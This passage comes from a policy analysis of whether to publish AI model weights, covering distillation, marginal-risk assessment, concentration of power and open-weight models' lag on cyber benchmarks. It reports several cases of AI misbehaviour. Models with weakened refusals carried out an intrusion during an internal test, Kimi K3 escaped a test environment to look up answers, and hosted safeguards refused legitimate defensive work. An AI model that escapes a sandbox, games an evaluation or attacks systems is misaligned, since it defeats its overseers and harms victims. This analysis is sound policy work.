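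China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies gave no evidence. Some American companies also defend the technique. In a July letter supporting open-weight models, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and other signatories asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation.

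Much of this dispute is about whether the practice is wrongful. It is less clear how much ability the practice passes on, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. If the exchanges linked to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total about 300 billion tokens, well short of the trillions developers use to train a large model from scratch. But they could matter more than their volume suggests, since Anthropic says the companies in its February report targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding and tool use.

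Even those who accuse Chinese developers of distillation say it has limits. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best US models but not level with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as a reason Chinese progress does not prove those limits have failed.

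Providers can also make their models harder to distil. In October Anthropic reported early results in which new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If outsiders confirm this, a developer that protects its model's outputs as well as its weights could keep its lead for longer.

### Cheaper training

A developer that can afford the computing can also reproduce another's work from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million processor-hours at $1.80 each. That figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and Llama 2 is now far behind the best models, so it doesn't show what reproducing a current model would cost.

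High costs keep a capability out of reach only while they stay high. Suppose the first developer spends $100 million to reach a capability, and the cost of matching it halves every year. Matching it would cost about $6 million after four years and less than $1 million after seven. This rate is hypothetical, and secrecy about training methods would slow others down, but any fall in cost increases the number of groups that could publish an equal model.

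### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure that assessors repeat for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
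5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For phishing emails, the fourth step has to allow for filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Four, including one on biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. Open-weight models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the incomplete studies are insufficient to show that open-weight models have increased the danger, but that these gaps do not make the studies wrong.

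They also applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools. That assessment dates from early 2024 and needs repeating for today's far more capable models. They found the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Open-weight image generators let non-experts depict a specific person, and many run on a laptop.

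Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The result also depends on the baseline. A new model may add little compared with last month's open-weight models but a lot compared with a search engine. Bateman and colleagues regard the choice of baseline as an open research question.

If every developer uses the latest release as its baseline, small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if a rule allows each new model to add up to 10% to the danger from models already public, 25 releases that each use the full allowance will make the danger almost eleven times as great. Wallace and colleagues advise considering absolute risk as well, which would guard against this. A fixed baseline, such as the models public in a particular year, would also reveal the accumulated increase.

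Expected releases are a worse baseline than actual ones for judging what a new release adds. If two developers each expect the other to publish a similar model, each can claim that its own release adds nothing, and both may publish models they would otherwise have withheld.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may publish too much even if they all care only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, somebody may overestimate its value and go ahead, so the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a grazier,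 did so in 1859, thinking that a few would do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

If each of $N$ developers has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. This assumes that all ten have a model with the capability and that their errors are independent. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10%. Developers share some tests, so the actual figure is probably between 10% and 65%. Commercial pressure could increase each developer's chance of error, but the unilateralist's curse arises without it.

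Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the step. If one of ten developers publishes its weights, the capability stays available even if the other nine withhold theirs.

Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a remedy that needs no communication, in which each developer asks what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group. In their numerical example, a sole agent should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four agents should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. A developer about to publish a capability that several others have kept private should therefore treat their restraint as a warning, though only a weak one if they kept their weights private to sell access.

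The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly assume the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, when those who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid it. Another, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their call for conformity. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule of deferring to others, but it is less persuasive for publishing weights, because one developer's caution usually does little damage when there are many others. If the model is safe, one of them will probably publish something similar.

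### A rival in the two-period example

In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of danger, a harm of 30 and a benefit of 1 per period, waiting was worth 0.95 and publishing at once 0.5. This assumed that nobody else would publish. Now let $r$ be the chance that a rival publishes an equal model in the second period. If the model is safe, the rival changes nothing, because the developer would publish then anyway. If it is dangerous, the rival's release brings a benefit of 1 and a harm of 30, a net loss of 29. Waiting is then worth

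$$0.95-0.05\times 29\,r=0.95-1.45r,$$

which is more than 0.5 only if $r$ is below about 0.31. Four rivals that each have an independent 10% chance of publishing would be enough to raise $r$ to 0.34.

Hosting the model first loses less value to a rival's release. A fifth of the harm has already happened by the second period, so the release adds the remaining 24 in harm, less the benefit of 1. The value of hosting first is therefore $1.65-1.15r$.

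| Chance of a rival release | Publish now | Wait | Host first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Even if a rival is certain to publish, hosting first is no worse than publishing at once. Distillation could make a rival release more likely if the model is hosted than if it is kept private. But even if keeping it private reduced $r$ to zero, hosting would still be better as long as $r$ under hosting stayed below about 0.61.

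The calculation makes several assumptions about the rival:

- It publishes although everyone knows by then that the model is dangerous, because it rejects the evidence or does not care.
- Its model is as useful and as harmful as the developer's, and two releases do no more harm than one.
- The developer's decision does not affect $r$.
- A release does as much harm in the second period as in the first.

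The last two assumptions are the most doubtful, and relaxing them tends to favour waiting. A developer that publishes early gives rivals weights to build on, while one that waits and reports a danger may persuade some of them to hold back. If people used the extra time to prepare, so that a later release caused a harm of 20 instead of 30, waiting would be better than publishing at once as long as $r$ was below about 0.47.

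The break-even point also depends on the size of the possible harm. A 5% chance of a rival release is enough to remove the advantage of waiting when the harm is 22, but the chance has to reach about 80% when the harm is 100. The argument that someone else will publish it anyway is therefore a good reason to release a moderately risky model, but a poor reason to release a very dangerous one unless the rival release is close to certain.

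### When restraint prevents, delays or does neither

A developer that withholds a model's weights keeps a capability from the public only while no one else with that capability releases it. The weights must also stay secure, and no one who would publish the capability must be able to copy it through distillation. One developer cannot maintain these conditions alone for long, because as costs fall, more groups gain the capability and could choose to publish it.

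In most cases, the leading developer's restraint only delays public access until a rival catches up, through distillation or another route. GPT-2 stayed private for months, and Amodei's estimate for distillation also implies a lead of months. Whether such a short delay is useful depends on what defenders do with it.

One developer's restraint does not keep a capability out of reach when an equally capable open-weight model is already public. Nor does it stop a government from training a powerful model for its own use, which worries Amodei most. But a model can have some abilities that open-weight models already have and others that they lack. If Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 are right, keeping Fable 5's weights private could not withhold the ability to produce the exploit demonstration that alarmed the US government, but it could still withhold any abilities that no open-weight model has.

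## Permanence as a reason for open release

Developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published, and this also protects the people who use them. A hospital, a ministry or a small company with its own copy can keep running the model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order from its government. Supporters of open release base several arguments on this, which need to be considered separately because an argument for publishing an ordinary model may not justify publishing a dangerous one.

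### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's answer

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. Michael Kratsios of the White House said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled US models to build it, and the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

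On 24 July technology companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list of signatories grew to about 270 and includes Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition, free customers from depending on one provider and let more people find and fix flaws. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

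Anthropic did not sign. Amodei answered on 27 July that he also opposes a ban, since banning US businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he wants mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, partly because nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. He also rejects the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

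Both sides oppose a ban, so their main practical disagreement is over when evidence is needed. If harm is demonstrated only after a model's weights are published, it is too late to withdraw them.

Mandatory tests would come early enough, but they would probably fall harder on open-weight models than Amodei's even-handed wording suggests. In June Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. A hosted model might pass a test with the help of filters, which a downloader would switch off in an open-weight model, so two equally capable models could get different results. Such a rule would ban open-weight models above some capability level, but not all open-weight models. The signatories neither ask for mandatory testing nor reject it.

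Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. It was valued at $965 billion in May and is preparing to list its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses him of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily satisfy, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

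Nvidia sells processors that run AI models from any developer. Analysts told The Daily Upside that cheap open models shift value from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia's hardware. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and it warned that restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well. They depend on closed models, as Anthropic does, and Axios reports that they at first abstained and signed later.

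### Security against withdrawal

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that one government order can cut off a hosted model for customers everywhere. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, questions whether the order was neutral regulation, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If the order was not neutral, customers abroad lost a service because of a dispute that did not involve them.

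Such interruptions may not matter much to a customer who can wait. An outage of 18 days a year removes about 5% of a service, so a hosted model that is 10% more useful than the best open one would still be the better choice. A hospital that relies on a model at admission could lose far more than 5% of the model's value, so it needs a fallback that nobody can switch off, though the fallback only has to do the hospital's work. The need for such fallbacks is a strong reason to publish good models for ordinary tasks, but a weak reason to publish a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

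Publishers also cannot limit permanence to deserving users. The permanence that stops anyone from disabling the hospital's copy also protects a copy held by a gang that holds hospitals to ransom. Private contracts can provide some of the same security more selectively. A provider could install a copy on a customer's own machines, or deposit one with a third party that hands it over if the provider fails. However, small customers would struggle to negotiate such terms, and a government could override them, so contracts cannot fully replace the security of published weights.

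### Countries and firms without frontier models

A government that cannot train an advanced model usually has to choose between open weights and a foreign company's service. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for open weights from the perspective of the Global South.

Gomes cites research that found only 39 countries had public cloud regions, where companies rent out computing from local data centres. Thirty of those countries had regions with GPUs, the processors that most AI models run on. The United States and China together had 49 GPU-equipped regions and the rest of the world had 52. Computing capacity is more concentrated, with about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Most countries therefore cannot train a competitive model, but they can download a smaller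 one, adapt it to local needs and run it on ordinary servers without sending their citizens' data abroad.

Gomes argues that falling prices will not solve the problem, because a country that uses a cheap foreign service still depends on the company that provides it, and because training remains expensive. He reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

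Gomes expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to unsupervised AI tools, countries will rely more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation. As evidence that people get around restrictions, he cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors.

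This evidence supports his prediction only by analogy. The employees used services already open to the public, and the smugglers moved hardware already on sale. A restriction on publication applies earlier, because users cannot share weights that never left the developer. His prediction is more convincing if the restriction covers only one country's developers while developers elsewhere keep publishing, which is the more likely situation.

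Open weights also provide less independence than the word "sovereignty" suggests. A country that runs a downloaded model still imports its processors and waits for a foreign developer to publish the next version. Gomes accepts that running somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one. A government might also come to depend on Chinese releases instead of American services. Permanence makes depending on releases safer in one respect, since a supplier that stops publishing cannot disable the version already in use.

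Rich countries value this freedom too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified networks cut off from the internet, without negotiating a usage policy. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon certain uses of Claude because it controlled access to the model. No developer has that power over published weights, so only domestic law and politics limit what a government does with its copy, and citizens of a country with weak courts may have little reason to welcome their government's freedom.

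Gomes does not oppose all restrictions. He accepts that they can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and says the equalising potential of open weights is inseparable from their dangers.

### Outside scrutiny

Researchers who study a hosted model can lose access to it when the provider updates or retires it. Published weights let others repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and the developer cannot end a critic's work by closing an account. The signatories of the July letter add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that publishing weights can advance safety research, but calls it irresponsible to release models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

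Independent inspection would be especially useful for finding deliberate deception. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends developing methods to detect "secret loyalties", hidden agendas that make an AI system serve someone's interests against its stated purpose. A developer that had planted such an agenda would be unlikely to allow an inspection, but it could not prevent one after publishing the weights.

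Good scrutiny requires access for enough independent people, which is far fewer than everyone. Özcan and colleagues' tiered scheme would give credentialed researchers the weights of a dangerous model without a public release. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer can choose its reviewers and limit their work, as OpenAI did with METR's review of gpt-oss. A legal right of access for outside reviewers would remove much of that weakness. For a dangerous model, such access seems better than publication, which gives attackers the weights at the same time as researchers. Publication is cheaper if the model is harmless, and it gives access to people no committee would have thought to approve.

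### The Hugging Face case and tools for defenders

Safeguards on hosted models sometimes block legitimate security work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face staff say that after switching to their own copy of GLM-5.2, they did in hours what would usually take days.

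Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that Sacks concluded there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models, told Forlini that they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure.

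Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives similar advice. He argues that a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute for a model that the defender has already tested. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

Hosted models refused to help a defender with an urgent and legitimate need, and a published model was good enough for the job. This shows that the problem is real, but one case cannot show how often it happens, or whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. It also does not show that GLM-5.2 did better than a hosted model would have done without the refusals. Hugging Face had expert staff and suitable processors, which many victims of an attack lack.

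On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test in which they were made less likely to refuse requests. It then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. Such programmes weaken the case for publishing weights if defenders can join before an emergency, though the provider still decides whom to admit.

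Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that would not refuse. A private licence for such a model could have met that need equally well, without the model being irrevocable or available to everyone. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack. It could not have done this to copies held by other people.

### A check on concentrated power

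Keeping weights private leaves a capability with the few organisations that already have it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing process in which more data gives a company better models, better models attract more users, and those users generate more data. It says that only five companies control the leading models and predicts that this concentration will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established".

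Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a more extreme outcome. Once AI systems surpass human experts at AI research, the leading project could gain a huge advantage over its rivals. Its chief executive or a government official could then demand exclusive access to the best systems, perhaps on security grounds, and use them to seize power. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent AI systems.

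Publishing weights would reduce such an advantage, but it does not redistribute computing power. Suppose one group controls 75% of the computing power available for running a model. If only that group has the weights, it controls all the work the model does. If everyone has the weights and uses their processors equally well, the group still controls 75% of that work. The others' share rises from nothing to 25%, which may help them resist some abuses but does not make them equals. The leading project can also keep its best model private whatever others publish, so other groups' releases limit its power only if their models are nearly as good.

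Open models can also lead to market concentration. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes both positive and negative effects of open release on concentration. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, a central platform for open models. If regulators approve Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main supplier of AI processors will control that platform. Nvidia has promised to keep it open and not to require Nvidia technology. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Nvidia will still be able to see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download.

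Tse and colleagues regard the diffusion of power as a real benefit of open weights, but they say such benefits do not determine whether a particular frontier model should be released.

### Which mistake could be corrected later

Public access to a dangerous capability and entrenched control over a private one could both be permanent, but different people could correct each.

| | Dangerous capability made public | Control entrenched in a company | Control entrenched in a state |
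|---|---|---|---|
| Who could respond | Defenders and governments, but nobody can recall the weights | Regulators, courts, legislatures, rival developers or the company itself | Voters, courts and other states |
| What they could do | Repair weaknesses, prepare treatments, prosecute misuse | Break up the company, order it to give access, or publish a rival model | Replace the government, overrule it or put pressure on it |
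| What would stop them | Attack stays easier than defence | The company gains power over the institutions that regulate it | The rulers disable courts and elections |

Market concentration looks the easiest of the three to correct. Kimi K3 made performance close to that of the best US models publicly available less than a year after *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicted a nearly irreversible oligopoly. A company can end its exclusive control of a model in a day by publishing the weights. It may be reluctant to do so, but a legislature could order it to share access.

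State power is harder to check, although courts can still do so in some countries. Mishcon de Reya reports that a US federal judge ruled the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unenforceable. A decision to withhold weights can be corrected only while someone other than their holder can force a change. If a ruler used AI to replace the soldiers and officials he now needs, that outside power could be lost permanently. If openly released weights proved dangerous, people could at least keep building defences, but they could not bring back anyone killed in the meantime.

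The earlier two-period example shows roughly how large the political benefit of immediate publication must be to justify it. With a 5% chance of danger and a harm of 30, hosting the model first was worth 1.65 and publishing at once was worth 0.5. Immediate publication is therefore better only if it reduces the expected loss from entrenched control by more than 1.15. If entrenchment would cause a loss of 100, publishing immediately must make it more than 1.15 percentage points less likely than hosting first would. If the loss would be 1,000, the reduction must be more than 0.115 percentage points.

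Releasing one model is unlikely to change the distribution of power by a whole percentage point when similar models are close behind, but a rule that kept every advanced model private for decades might do so. The fear of entrenchment is therefore a better argument against permanent secrecy than against a short delay.

This argument also depends on what the model can do. Citizens could use a capable research assistant to examine official records, or a security tool to protect a newspaper from a hostile government. Giving everyone the ability to design a virus would provide no comparable check on a ruler, since citizens could not use it without endangering themselves.

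## Which capability levels are already public

The arguments for and against publishing weights both depend on what people can already download. A capability level is a specific task that a model can do to a specified standard, such as finding exploitable software flaws unaided. Its window is the period in which developers can still keep that capability from the public by withholding weights.

### When a window has closed

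A window has closed when all of these are true:

- An open-weight model has the capability.
- Enough people can afford to run that model to cause the harm in question.
- Safeguards do not stop them from using it for that harm.

How many people must be able to use a capability before it counts as public depends on the harm. Faked sexual images do widespread damage because so many people can make them, so it matters whether the model runs on a laptop. A single competent group could carry out a biological attack, so a model that only well-funded groups can run may already be too public.

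Refusal training seldom keeps a window open for long, though filtering the training data may do so in some fields.

Three dates help to place a capability level: when a hosted model first had it, when an open-weight model first matched that, and when a matching open-weight model first ran on consumer hardware, meaning a computer that an individual might own. The open-weight lag is the time between the first two dates. A window is open if no open-weight model comes close to the capability. It is closing if an open-weight model shows part of the capability, or has all of it but is too expensive for most of the people who might misuse it. Its status is unknown if there is too little evidence to judge.

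### How far open-weight models lag

Evaluators estimate how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding how long ago a hosted model first matched the best open-weight model's current score. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, or about 7 points on the index. It puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

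Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. This is consistent with a four-month lag, because another company may have reached the open-weight model's score well after GPT-5 came out, and the leaders may then have improved quickly. Open-weight models can therefore be much less capable than the leaders even when they are only a few months behind.

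UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only cybersecurity. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts to attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

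That range makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look better than it is. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. However, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models in general, because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is at the same time. In simplified form, a model of ability $a$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability $p$, where

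$$\frac{p}{1-p}=10^{(a-d)/400}.$$

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and level with Opus 4.6 from February in cybersecurity. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In October, Epoch AI estimated how far the newer GLM-5.3 lags in cybersecurity (*Open-weight models*).

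| Evaluator | Field | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, tests of April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
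| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures leave it unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch AI's estimates suggest they are, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in cybersecurity. The lag is probably between three and eight months, depending on the model and the tests.

Publishing a model's weights can increase the capability available to a criminal by more than the lag between hosted and open-weight models implies. UK AISI and CAISI try to measure the most a model can do, so CAISI tested the US hosted models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Some hosted models are not on general sale. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Someone whom every host would refuse cannot use such a model,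 but can use an equally capable open-weight model as soon as it is published.

### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, which inflates the model's score. CAISI guards against this with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. SWE-bench Verified is a public test that draws on real bugs in well-known software.

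| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2's score was 93% of GPT-5.5's on the public test but only 53% on PortBench, the private one. Leaked questions may not explain the whole gap, since the tests require different skills and Opus 4.8 also did much worse on PortBench. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, although Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

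Some tests are now too easy to show which model is better. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer that mostly reports results from such tests can truthfully claim to have caught up.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public tests would really be nearly eight months. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. This does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing some of Z.AI's published scores.

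Open-weight models may also be weaker at long or unfamiliar tasks than at short, familiar ones. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at working out the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, which few developers are likely to train for. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged further on simulated networks than on short tasks, but considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few networks. Jack Clark (2026), discussing this result in *Import AI 465*, thinks open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models.

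Kimi K3 approached the best US models in general performance in July 2026 but was far behind them on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

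A model can also cheat on a benchmark. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers online. A score from such a run would not show that the model could do the task.

### The strongest open-weight models

Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the most capable open-weight model released by early November 2026. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls it the company's flagship. Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training.

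Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot ran these tests itself, and Constantin notes that nobody had checked the results independently. Given the experience with Kimi K3, the results are weak evidence that the model matches Opus 5.5 at anything dangerous.

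Moonshot's figures for hacking are more worrying, even though it filtered the training data. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot also ran the test on DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. If that figure is right, the filter kept little hacking ability from the public, because people could already download a model that scored slightly better.

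The other leading model is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists the weights' release date as 4 September and reports about 410,000 downloads within the first month. On 16 October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, roughly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes and fill the memory of 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes and 18 processors. At $25,000 per processor, the price in the earlier Llama example, the processors would cost $1.75 million for the uncompressed weights or $450,000 for the compressed ones, excluding servers and electricity.

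The model uses only some of its weights for each token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, uses 104 billion. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights. Someone with a home computer could keep the weights on disk and read the ones needed for each token. With weights stored at half a byte each and a fast disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second, each token would take more than seven seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about two hours. This would be far too slow for an attack on UK AISI's simulated network, for which the institute allows up to 100 million tokens.

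Renting processors is much cheaper than buying them. At $1.80 an hour each, the rate Kapoor and colleagues used for Llama 2, 18 processors cost about $32 an hour. People can also pay a hosting company by the token. UK AISI estimated that one full run at its network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the hosted Opus models they roughly matched. The cost of hardware therefore keeps Kimi K3 off home computers, but a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could afford to run it.

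Hosting companies could still refuse such a group or notice what it was doing. Moonshot has some influence over the larger ones, because K3.1 Pro's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year. A group that rents processors and runs its own copy avoids this control, though the rental company may still ask who it is.

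Kimi K3 may not run well on home computers for about a decade. A high-end gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about one forty-fourth of the size of the model's compressed file. If that memory doubled every two years, which is only an assumption, a card could hold the whole file in about 11 years.

An attacker could use any model with the same abilities as Kimi K3. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer processors matched the best AI systems within a year. If this still holds, a gaming computer should be able to run a model as capable as Kimi K3 by about July 2027. That estimate is for general performance. Long autonomous attacks may need larger models, so hardware could limit them for longer.

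### Six capability levels

The dates below are approximate, and those marked "inferred" come from the measured lags because no direct test exists.

| Capability level | First hosted model | First open-weight match | First match on consumer hardware | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic synthetic images | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | Closed |
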